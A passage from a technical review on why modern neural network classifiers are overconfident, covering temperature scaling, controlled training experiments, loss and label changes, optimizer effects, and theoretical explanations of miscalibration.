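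The effect on NLL gives a check that does not depend on bins, because any fall in NLL from a new temperature comes from better calibration, apart from sampling noise. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's NLL by 30% and LeNet's by only 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, where the two networks had similar ECEs, the reductions were 36% and 2%. The newer network was therefore much more overconfident than LeNet on both datasets, at least in its high confidence in wrong answers, which NLL penalizes most heavily.

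### The same designs, trained again

CIFAR-100 did not exist in 1998, so Guo and colleagues had to train the LeNet themselves. Its design was old, but its calibration may have depended on how they trained it.

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) also trained LeNet-5 and ResNet-110 on the same two datasets while developing a more flexible recalibration method in *Beyond temperature scaling*. Their ResNets closely matched the earlier ones, but their LeNets were much less accurate, with error rates of 27.3% on CIFAR-10 and 66.4% on CIFAR-100, and had higher ECEs. Each cell in the table below gives the value from Guo and colleagues first, then the value from Kull and colleagues.

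| Dataset | Network | ECE | ECE divided by error rate | Fall in NLL from temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 3.0%, 5.2% | 0.19, 0.19 | 2%, 3% |
| | ResNet-110 | 4.6%, 4.8% | 0.74, 0.74 | 36%, 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.9%, 12.1% | 0.11, 0.18 | 0.5%, 5% |
| | ResNet-110 | 16.5%, 18.5% | 0.59, 0.65 | 30%, 36% |

The difference in ECE between the older and newer networks is not consistent across the two studies. In the second set of results, the order on CIFAR-10 is reversed, and the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 6. An ECE of 12% is also hard to call good calibration. The other two columns are much more consistent. In both studies, ECE was a far larger share of the error rate for the ResNet than for the older network, and temperature scaling removed a far larger share of the ResNet's NLL.

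The second study also qualifies the claim that miscalibration is low-dimensional. Kull and colleagues measured the calibration of every class, not just the predicted one. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, temperature scaling reduced this class-wise error by 52% and vector scaling by 53%. For LeNet, temperature scaling reduced it by 19% and vector scaling by 57%. The older design therefore had errors that differed from class to class, which a single temperature could not correct.

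Newer networks also still had some class-wise errors after temperature scaling. A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 had a top-label ECE of only 0.8%, but its probabilities for some classes were consistently too high or too low. Kull and colleagues also stopped matrix scaling from overfitting by penalizing large offsets and large interactions between classes. With these penalties, matrix scaling reduced the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 2.7% and gave a slightly lower NLL than temperature scaling (1.07 against 1.09), so temperature scaling had corrected most, but not all, of the correctable error.

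### From two snapshots to a trend

The 2005 and 2017 studies differ in much more than the age of their networks, although they are often read together as showing that neural networks were once calibrated and then stopped being so. The earlier study used tabular data with two classes and 4,000 training cases, and its diagrams show networks selected for good calibration. The later study used mostly photographs, with up to 1,000 classes and much larger training sets, and followed the published training recipes for its newer image networks. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted the probability of "yes", whereas Guo and colleagues measured confidence in the predicted class.

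The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the film-review network had an ECE of 6.63% with only two classes. Of the tasks in the 2017 study, this one is the most similar to the 2005 problems, but its inputs were sentences, and Guo and colleagues did not train an older kind of network on them for comparison.

The comparison of LeNet and ResNet uses the same images and the same measure for both networks, so differences in data or measurement can't explain the gap in calibration. But the two designs differ in several respects at once, including depth, shortcut connections and normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. With only one old design, it also can't show whether calibration worsened gradually between 1998 and 2016 or changed abruptly with one innovation. The newest networks in the study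 date from 2016 and 2017, so its results can't show whether later designs were also overconfident.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. To narrow down the possible causes, they separately varied depth, width, normalization and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in further experiments.

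## Controlled training experiments

Guo and colleagues looked for causes of miscalibration by training series of networks in which only one factor varied, then plotting test error and ECE against that factor.

### Depth, width, normalization and weight decay

To test depth, "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" added layers to a ResNet with 64 convolutional filters per layer. Each filter scans the image for one small pattern. To test width, the paper kept the depth at 14 layers and added filters. On CIFAR-100, the larger networks in both series generally made fewer errors but had a substantially higher ECE.

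This is better evidence for the trend than their comparison of published designs because the pattern appears within a single design. In that comparison, more accurate networks were less calibrated only if LeNet was included. Extra capacity made calibration worse, but even the smallest networks in the two series were somewhat miscalibrated.

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch of training examples, which makes deep networks easier to train. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy improved slightly but calibration got worse, at both high and low learning rates. They could not say how the rescaling affects the final probabilities.

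Weight decay penalizes large weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested its effect on a 110-layer ResNet whose only other safeguards against overfitting were batch normalization and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). As weight decay increased, accuracy first rose and then fell. Calibration kept improving well past the most accurate setting, then worsened slightly at the very end. The paper suggests that the decay may have become strong enough there to hamper training.

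The weight decay result shows that accuracy and calibration can improve together. When decay was too weak, strengthening it improved both. Beyond the most accurate setting, more decay reduced accuracy but continued to improve calibration, so an engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will stop before reaching the best calibration. Guo and colleagues note that the top ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

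### The training curve

Guo and colleagues also tracked a single 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth as it trained on CIFAR-100. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately after the first cut. Test NLL then rose over the rest of training, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%.

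Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. That confidence is justified on the training images but not on test images, where the network still makes mistakes.

A two-class example shows the effect. Suppose the predicted class's logit is 2 higher than the other logit for every image, so the network's confidence is always 0.88. The network classifies all its training images and 75% of its test images correctly. Doubling the logits raises every confidence to 0.98 without changing the predictions.

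| | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 75% |
| Doubled logits | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 75% |

Training on NLL therefore favours the doubled logits, although they increase overconfidence on the test images from 13 to 23 percentage points.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, looked at which test images cause the rise in NLL. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. Test NLL and ECE both rose after the first learning rate cut at epoch 150. The whole increase in NLL came from misclassified images, while NLL on correctly classified ones kept falling. As the explanation predicts, the network still moved training images into the highest confidence bin during the last 50 epochs, even though it had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300.

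Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to growing weights, since the NLL of a training image approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit. But scaling up the logits is probably not the only cause. *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) tests an optimizer designed to stop a network from lowering its loss through such scaling. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 16.1% with this optimizer and 16.8% with the ordinary one, and temperature scaling brought both down to 1.5%. If scaling up the logits caused most of the overconfidence, blocking it should have made a much larger difference. Either the optimizer blocks it only partly, or the logits also grow for other reasons, such as the network learning features that separate the training images more widely.

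Guo and colleagues concluded that the network trades the quality of its probabilities for accuracy. That is true of its probabilities before recalibration, but NLL also depends on refinement, which is how well the network separates the classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* reports that calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minimums at different times in training, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. It recommends choosing the epoch with the best refinement and recalibrating afterwards. On this reading, a network whose NLL rises late in training may still be getting better at separating the classes.

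Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping early to protect calibration, keeping the epoch with the best validation ECE. This lowered the test ECE of the network trained on NLL, but its test error was significantly higher.

### Reused images and fresh ones

If overconfidence comes from fitting the training labels too closely, a large network should stay calibrated when it has too much data to fit in that way. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this by measuring ECE on the training data as well as on test data. They start from an inequality that holds for any two numbers:

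test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

A network can have a high test ECE only if it is miscalibrated on its training data or its calibration does not carry over to new data.

The experiments used CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and another network labelled them. In the main experiments, networks learned to tell cars from trucks. Some trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, while others trained on new images in every epoch, a million in all. Both groups processed the same number of images, counting repeats.

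In one run with reused images, the network was a small vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches.

- After 608 batches its test error was still high, but it was well calibrated on both training and test images.
- After 992 batches test error had fallen, but test ECE had begun to rise. Most predictions now had a confidence of 0.9 or more.
- By batch 4,032 training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE was close to the test error.

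By the end, the network was about as overconfident as its error rate allowed.

With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout training, including early on, when the network still made many mistakes. The two runs had similar test ECEs until about batch 500 and then diverged.

Training ECE was close to zero in nearly all the experiments, even when training error was high. This makes sense because NLL is a proper scoring rule. If a network's confidences on the training data were all too high, shrinking its logits would lower the training loss, so the optimizer would tend to shrink them.

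The other main finding is that the gap between test ECE and training ECE stayed below the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error, throughout training. This held for ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet, plain convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of transformers). It also held with all ten classes and 25,000 images. When training ECE is near zero, a network with a small generalization gap therefore has a small test ECE.

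If training ECE is zero, mean confidence on the training images equals training accuracy. If the network is overconfident in every bin on the test images, test ECE equals mean test confidence minus test accuracy. Under both conditions, test ECE is no larger than the generalization gap exactly when the network is, on average, no more confident on test images than on training images. It would be odd for a network to be more confident on test images, and Carrell and colleagues say that the bound may not be surprising.

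These results suggest that overconfidence comes from overfitting rather than from size itself. The same design was overconfident when it could memorize its training images and calibrated when it could not. Size still matters, because a larger network can fit a given training set more completely. Suppose a small network has a training error of 30% and a test error of 40%, while a larger one has errors of 0% and 30%. The larger network is more accurate, but its generalization gap is 30 points instead of 10, which leaves more room for overconfidence. A similar effect may explain the depth and width results of Guo and colleagues. It would also explain why strong weight decay helped calibration even after it began to hurt accuracy, since weight decay keeps a network from fitting the training labels fully.

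However, the generalization gap only sets an upper limit on a network's ECE, which can vary widely below it. Once training error reaches zero, the gap equals the test error, so any further gain in test accuracy lowers the limit. Yet late in the CIFAR-100 run described above, NLL got worse while test error fell, which the generalization gap alone cannot explain.

Carrell and colleagues left out data augmentation and pretraining to make the difference between reused and fresh images as clear as possible. They also say that neither of their findings is universal and that they cannot yet say exactly when either one holds.

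### Changing the loss or the labels

If the standard explanation is right, overconfidence should shrink when training no longer rewards near-certainty on images the network already classifies correctly. Three well-known changes to training remove that reward in different ways.

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already predicts well. If p is the probability given to the correct class, the loss is

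−(1 − p)^γ × log p

where γ is a number chosen in advance. With γ = 0 this is ordinary NLL. With γ = 3, an example with p = 0.9 pulls on the weights of the last layer with less than half a percent of the force it has under NLL, while an example with p = 0.2 pulls slightly harder than before. Mukhoti and colleagues got their best results by using γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

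Label smoothing changes the training target from 1 to 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and from 0 to α/K for each of the others, where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and α = 0.05, the targets are 0.9505 and 0.0005. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit is 7.55 above each of the others, so minimizing the loss no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) measured how label smoothing affects calibration in image classification and English-to-German translation.

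Mixup blends training examples in pairs, along with their labels. If a blend is 70% one image and 30% another, its label is 70% the first image's class and 30% the second's. A parameter, α, controls how strongly the pairs mix. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) compared mixup with ordinary training and label smoothing.

The table gives test ECE for ordinary training and for each change. The translation ECE is for predictions of the next word or word fragment.

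| Change | Network and data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| | TreeLSTM, film reviews | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Label smoothing | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| | Inception-v4, ImageNet | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| | Transformer, translation | 5.6% | 1.9% |
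| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| Mixup, moderate | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, strong (α = 1) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 9.1% |

The large reductions came with little or no loss of accuracy. The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, for example, had a test error of 23.3% when trained with NLL and 23.2% with focal loss. The extreme confidence that NLL produces is therefore not necessary for accuracy.

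However, the changes lower confidence whether or not it was too high, and they often raised ECE where it was already low. Thulasidasan and colleagues say that strong mixup made their networks underconfident. Focal loss must have done the same on the film reviews, because the best temperature afterwards was 0.7, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence.

These reductions in ECE are weak evidence about causes, because anything that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE of an overconfident network, whatever made it overconfident. Temperature scaling, which does not change training, did about as well as label smoothing. It brought the ECE of Müller and colleagues' three ordinarily trained networks down to 2.1%, 2.2% and 1.8%. In translation, label smoothing also gave a higher NLL than ordinary training at every temperature they tried, so the smoothed network's probabilities were apparently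 less informative even though it was calibrated.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that the last-layer weights were at first larger with focal loss than with NLL, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, when the network trained on NLL became miscalibrated. They also trained networks on the Brier score, which reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 from 17.5% to 6.5% with almost no change in accuracy. The Brier score also rewards complete certainty on the training labels, but its gradient shrinks faster as predictions approach certainty. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 on the correct one, its gradient on the logits is about 4% as large as that of NLL. Calibration therefore seems to depend on the size of the loss's gradient near certainty, as well as on where the loss reaches its minimum.

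Thulasidasan and colleagues ran a control for mixup in which they blended the images as before but gave each blend the full label of whichever image made up more of it. The training images still varied widely, but each label now assigned full probability to one class. This version did not give the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the softened labels must contribute, not just the extra variety. In another experiment, they trained for 1,000 epochs. The training loss went to zero with ordinary training, but with mixup it stayed well above zero and ECE showed no upward trend.

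The paper's mixup figures for CIFAR-100 call for some caution. One table lists an ECE of 3.5%, but a second lists 4.7% for what appears to be the same network, with the same accuracy of 79.57%. If 4.7% is correct, mixup barely improved on the 4.9% ECE of ordinary training.

The ResNet-18 of Thulasidasan and colleagues had an ECE of only 4.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues. Both groups used CIFAR-100 and ordinary NLL, and the ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate, classifying 78.3% of the test images correctly. Thulasidasan and colleagues generally reported the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which may partly explain the gap, but the two training recipes differ in other ways too. Training details that papers often mention only in passing can matter as much for ECE as the choice of network.

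### The choice of optimizer

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, is one such detail. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, compared five of them:

- gradient descent, which uses all the training data for every update;
- stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches;
- AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight;
- SAM, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss;
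- Muon, which makes updates about equally large in all directions.

They tracked ECE alongside the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in the most sensitive direction. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 200 units, because they had to compute the curvature again and again. On the CIFAR-10 training images, ECE and curvature rose together, peaked at about the same time and fell together. Their correlation ranged from 0.63 for Muon to 0.92 for SAM. (The temporary rise is an exception to the finding of Carrell and colleagues that training ECE stays near zero.)

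On test images, the link held for only some optimizers. The correlation was at least 0.96 for gradient descent, SGD and SAM, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. With Muon, training ECE fell to almost zero while test ECE stayed high.

If a network classifies every training image correctly, accuracy is 100% in every bin, and training ECE is the average of 1 − confidence. It approaches zero as confidence approaches 100%, so a near-zero value reveals little about calibration on new images. Morosini and colleagues relate training ECE to the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. They prove that, when all training predictions are correct, training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where K is the number of classes and Q is the average of exp(−margin). Q also limits the curvature, provided the logits do not become too sensitive to the weights. Muon produced unusually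 large training margins, which explains its low training ECE.

They also prove that test ECE is at most (K − 1)Q, with Q now averaged over test data. This bound isn't useful for a network that still makes many mistakes, because it can exceed 1, the largest possible ECE. A misclassified image has a negative margin, so its exp(−margin) is at least 1. With ten classes and 20% of images misclassified, the bound is at least 1.8.

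For a more realistic test, they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four of the optimizers. The last two columns give test ECE with label smoothing or focal loss in place of ordinary NLL training.

| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Training ECE | Test ECE | With label smoothing | With focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
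| Muon | 80.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 8.9% |

All four networks had a training accuracy of at least 99.5%, so the training data alone would not reveal the large differences in test ECE. Muon's test ECE was close to AdamW's and somewhat lower than SGD's, so its extreme behaviour in the smaller network may not be typical.

The most accurate network was also the best calibrated, and the network trained with SGD was the least accurate and the worst calibrated. This fits the work of Carrell and colleagues, since the generalization gap is essentially the test error when training error is near zero. It also shows that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration in the depth and width experiments does not always hold.

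Label smoothing and focal loss both raised ECE with SAM, which had left little overconfidence to remove. A recommendation to use either should therefore name the optimizer. Morosini and colleagues propose a different loss, which penalizes predictions that change when the image changes slightly. It lowered test ECE with every optimizer, and the largest drop was with Muon, from 6.5% to 1.9%.

These runs trained small networks for only 10,000 steps, or about 28 passes through the data, and even the best was well short of the 94% accuracy that the ResNet-110 of Guo and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10. *TreemapMix* (2026), which introduces a method for blending several training images, provides a little evidence on Muon at a larger scale. It compares Muon with AdamW and a close relative on ImageNet. Muon gave the highest accuracy in several configurations, often with a higher ECE, but each configuration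 was run only once, so some of those differences could be chance.

### From small networks to large pretrained ones

Most of the networks in these experiments started from random weights and passed many times over a fixed set of labelled examples, often only tens of thousands, until they made almost no training errors. A large pretrained model instead learns first from a far larger collection of data, and engineers then use it as it is or adapt it to a task with a little more training.

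*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a survey, still attributes miscalibration in general to high capacity and overfitting, and it suggests that pretraining may reduce the overfitting that comes from limited data. The fresh-image runs of Carrell and colleagues also suggest this, since a model that rarely meets the same example twice has little chance to memorize it. But applying their results to pretraining is an extrapolation, because their fresh images came from the same source as their test images, whereas pretraining data can differ a great deal from the task on which people later test the model. Their findings also concern networks trained on cross-entropy and do not cover models that go through a later stage of training with a different objective.

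These results are also hard to apply to larger models because developers usually increase network size and data together. Guo and colleagues enlarged the network but kept the same dataset, while Carrell and colleagues changed the supply of data but kept the same network. The experiments suggest that a larger network on the same data tends to become more overconfident and that more data counteracts this, but they do not show which effect is stronger when both grow a thousandfold.

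## Theoretical explanations of overconfidence

Most of the overconfident networks described so far were trained with NLL, which is a proper scoring rule. Minimizing it over unlimited data, with a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, would therefore produce a calibrated classifier. A theory of overconfidence has to explain which of these conditions fails and why confidence is usually too high rather than too low.

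A model that is too rigid can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with a single input, x. Half the examples belong to class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1.

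Logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, computes its logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and turns it into a probability with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). This smooth curve cannot reproduce the two steps in the true probability. The curve with the lowest expected NLL gives class 1 a probability of about 81% at x = 1. The true probability is 50% just below that point and 100% just above it, so the classifier is overconfident just below x = 1 and underconfident just above it.

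Rigidity can make a model either overconfident or underconfident, and deep networks are far more flexible than a single S-shaped curve. Limited training data is a more promising explanation for their overconfidence.

### Scaling up the logits

Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly, so that it separates the training data. For one of these images, let Δⱼ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of class j. This margin is positive for every wrong class. Multiplying all the network's logits by a number s changes the image's loss to

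log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−sΔⱼ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Every term in the sum shrinks as s grows, so the loss falls on every training image and no finite s is best. The confidence, 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−sΔⱼ)), rises towards 1. In the earlier two-class example, the margin of 2 gave a confidence of 0.881. Tripling the logits would raise the margin to 6 and the confidence to 0.998.

A single mistake on the training data stops this. The margin of a misclassified image is negative, so its loss grows without limit as s increases. Suppose a two-class network has the same confidence on all of 1,000 training images. If it gets 900 right, the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 90%, or a margin of 2.2. If it gets 999 right, the best confidence is 99.9%, or a margin of 6.9. If it gets all 1,000 right, the best margin is infinite. The best confidence always equals the training accuracy, whatever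 the accuracy on new images.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) summarizes earlier proofs that, on separable data, gradient-based training can keep increasing a network's weights and margins after the training error reaches zero. The proofs cover networks whose outputs are multiplied by a fixed power of c when all their weights are multiplied by c. The paper adds that larger margins do not necessarily worsen calibration, because accuracy may rise along with confidence.

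Accuracy on test images often does not keep up with confidence. Morosini and colleagues point out that cross-entropy raises the margins of training images until they are positive, but nothing raises the negative margins of misclassified test images.

### The limit in which ECE equals the error rate

If the logits keep growing, the confidence of every test prediction approaches 1, whether or not the prediction is right (unless two logits tie for the largest). The true calibration error then lies between two bounds:

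mean confidence − accuracy ≤ true calibration error ≤ (1 − accuracy) + (1 − mean confidence)

The upper bound holds because the gap between accuracy and confidence cannot exceed the sum of their distances from 1. As mean confidence approaches 1, both bounds approach 1 − accuracy, which is the test error. The same bounds apply to ECE on a test set for any choice of bins, so test ECE also approaches test error.

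Carrell and colleagues note that networks able to fit their whole training set would reach this limit if trained on cross-entropy forever. Their runs ended close to it, and they suggest that the remaining difference came from finite training time, a learning rate still above zero at the end, and binning. The margin also grows much more slowly as it gets larger. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is about 48 times smaller at a margin of 6 than at a margin of 2.

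The networks that Guo and colleagues tested had not reached the point where ECE equals the error rate, but the ratio of ECE to error rate was much higher for ResNet-110 than for LeNet.

Near the limit, the more accurate of two networks is also better calibrated, because its test error is lower. Logit scaling can therefore explain the trend reported in 2017 only if the older networks stayed far from the limit while the newer ones approached it. The ratios are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show whether the difference came from how completely each network fitted its training images.

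### Overconfidence with more data than parameters

Overconfidence does not require a model that can memorize its training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression is overconfident even under conditions that should favour calibration:

- Each input consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
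- The labels come from a logistic model with true weights w*, so the fitted model has the correct form.
- The number of examples, n, is much larger than d.
- Training minimizes NLL exactly, with no penalty on large weights.

The theorem applies when n and d both grow while the ratio d/n stays fixed at a small value. At every stated probability p between 50% and 100%, the true frequency is lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

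The proof starts from an exact formula for the true frequency of class 1 among inputs with a stated probability p:

frequency = average over Z of σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ × sin θ × Z )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ⁻¹(p) is the logit of p, ŵ is the fitted weight vector, and double bars denote a vector's length, or norm. The angle between the fitted and true weight vectors is θ, and Z is a standard normal random variable.

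With perfect weights, θ is zero, the lengths are equal, and the formula returns p. If estimation error makes ŵ too long, the ratio of the lengths is below 1, so the true logit is smaller than the stated one. If the error makes ŵ point in the wrong direction, cos θ is below 1, which has the same effect. The Z term then also adds variation that the classifier does not capture. This variation lowers the average frequency further where the logistic curve is flattening out, because a drop in the logit there lowers the probability by more than an equal rise increases it.

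Bai and colleagues simulated logistic regression with n = 2000 and d = 100 and found it overconfident at all confidence levels. They also varied d/n from 0.01 to 0.25 with true weights of length 1, and the average curves nearly matched the theoretical predictions.

Their approximations for small d/n give the size of each error. With 20 examples per weight, as in the simulation, and true weights of length 1, the fitted vector is about 16% too long and points about 25 degrees away from the true one. Inputs given a 90% probability of class 1 then belong to it about 84% of the time. The excess length alone accounts for roughly half of this gap. With 100 examples per weight, the gap at 90% shrinks to about 1.3 percentage points.

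Classical statistics, which keeps d fixed while n grows, does not reveal this bias. In that setting the calibration error is about as likely to be positive as negative.

Simple rescaling can correct this overconfidence. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, study a similar setting in which the labels follow a probit curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic curve. They prove that, with enough held-out data, Platt scaling converges to a calibrated predictor that is also the best one obtainable from the fitted logit alone. If the curve is symmetric, Platt scaling needs no offset and reduces to temperature scaling. For the example above, their formula gives a temperature of about 1.3.

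The direction of the error depends on the shape of the curve. Bai and colleagues prove that any smooth, symmetric curve that flattens throughout its upper half produces overconfidence at every level. As a counterexample they construct a curve very close to

½ + (z − sin z)/(4π), for z between −2π and 2π

which steepens just above zero. There the missed variation raises the average frequency, and the classifier is underconfident. In simulations this happened only for stated probabilities between 50% and 51%. Underconfidence at every level is impossible, because a curve that levels off at 1 must flatten somewhere. The counterexample shows that overconfidence is not a mathematical necessity, but it has little practical weight.

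To test the result on real inputs, they trained a multi-class logistic regression on the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. The model was overconfident, and it became more overconfident when they replaced the labels with artificial ones drawn from a logistic model, so a mismatch between model and data was not the cause.

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) reports that calibration error disappears with more data, but that this depends on fitting the same curve that generated the labels. The paper does not find this decay to zero when a logistic model is fitted to labels generated by a probit curve, and it states that some mismatch is to be expected in all real data.

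These results explain why moderate overconfidence is normal, but not why it should accompany higher accuracy. In logistic regression, adding uninformative inputs while n stays fixed increases the angle θ, which makes the model both less accurate and more overconfident.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Błasiok and colleagues ask when minimizing a proper loss does produce calibration. They start from the fact that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower the expected loss. For example, if class 1 occurs in only 70% of the cases where a predictor gives it a probability of 80%, replacing 80% with 70% lowers the expected loss.

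Real networks are never perfect, so the researchers prove an approximate version that allows only gentle adjustments. An output v may become v + η(v), where η cannot change faster than v itself. They call the largest reduction in squared loss from such an adjustment the post-processing gap, and prove for two-class predictors that

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE

where smCE is the smooth calibration error, a measure of miscalibration that does not jump when predictions change slightly. For example, a predictor that always gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads has a squared loss of 0.26. Changing the 60% to 50% lowers the loss to 0.25. The gap is 0.01, and the smooth calibration error is 0.1, so the first inequality is exact here.

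A similar result holds for NLL, with adjustments to the logit of up to 4 in either direction. So if a predictor is badly miscalibrated, some simple adjustment would noticeably lower its loss. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 is one such adjustment, as long as it moves no logit by more than 4.

This suggests why a deep network might be calibrated without being close to the best possible predictor. A few extra layers could make any gentle adjustment to its outputs, so if more layers would not lower the test loss, little miscalibration can remain. Logistic regression failed on the two overlapping classes because it has no layers that could adjust its logit nonlinearly.

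However, the condition concerns the loss on the whole population, while training minimizes the loss on a sample. Once a network separates its training images, greater confidence can lower the sample loss while raising the population loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why calibration changed between generations of networks. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so their training loss fell below their test loss. Current models learn from so much data that the two losses are nearly equal. The researchers present this link to deep networks as heuristic, since their theorems do not describe what gradient descent does in a real network.

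Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extend the theory to finite training sets. They study kernel methods, which make predictions from weighted similarities to the training examples. Training minimizes the average loss plus λ times the squared norm of the fitted function, a measure of its complexity. In the most favourable case, smooth calibration error on new data is, with high probability, at most about

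√λ + C/√(nλ)

plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. C is a constant, and the formula assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. A larger λ raises the first term, because the penalty keeps the function from fitting the training labels, but lowers the second, because simpler functions generalize better.

The guarantee is numerically weak. For the Laplace kernel, one of the kernels studied, C is 30. With 10,000 examples, the bound is above 1 even with the best λ, but smooth calibration error can never exceed 1 anyway. Bringing the first two terms down to 0.1 would take more than 100 million examples.

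The favourable case also requires that adjusting any function in the model's family gives another member of the family. The Laplace kernel meets this condition for a single input but not for several, and the Gaussian kernel never meets it. For the cases that fail the condition, Fujisawa and Futami prove a bound that shrinks more slowly as n grows.

Their experiments showed the predicted trade-off, with smooth calibration error lowest at an intermediate λ. For kernel logistic regression, the error fell again when λ became extremely large, because the classifier then predicted the base rate for every input, which made it calibrated but uninformative.

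### Why accuracy and calibration part during training

The theory in *Rethinking Early Stopping* shows how a classifier can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. It considers two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread but opposite centres. The best classifier is linear, with a weight vector w*. For any other linear classifier, two numbers determine its performance:

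- its confidence level, which is the length of its weight vector;
- its expertise, which is the length of w* times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Both lengths take the spread of the data into account. The error rate is Φ(−expertise/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and refinement also depends only on expertise. The classifier is calibrated exactly when its confidence level equals its expertise. Accuracy therefore depends only on the direction of the weights, while calibration also depends on their length.

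Suppose a classifier has a confidence level of 2 and an expertise of 2 at some point in training. It is calibrated and has an error rate of 15.9%. Further training improves its direction slightly, raising its expertise to 2.2, but doubles its weights, raising its confidence level to 4. The error rate falls to 13.6%, but predictions made with 95% confidence are now right only about 83% of the time. Dividing the logits by 4/2.2, or about 1.8, restores calibration and keeps the lower error rate.

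In this model, higher accuracy and overconfidence both result from the same additional training, and the first does not cause the second. The length of the weights need not match the quality of their direction. Once the training data are separable, scaling up the logits keeps lowering the training loss, so training continues to favor longer weights.

The paper measured the two parts of the loss in a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. It estimated refinement as the validation NLL after temperature scaling, and calibration error as the amount by which temperature scaling reduced that loss. Calibration error reached its minimum while refinement was still improving. One weakness is that any miscalibration a single temperature cannot correct counts as poor refinement.

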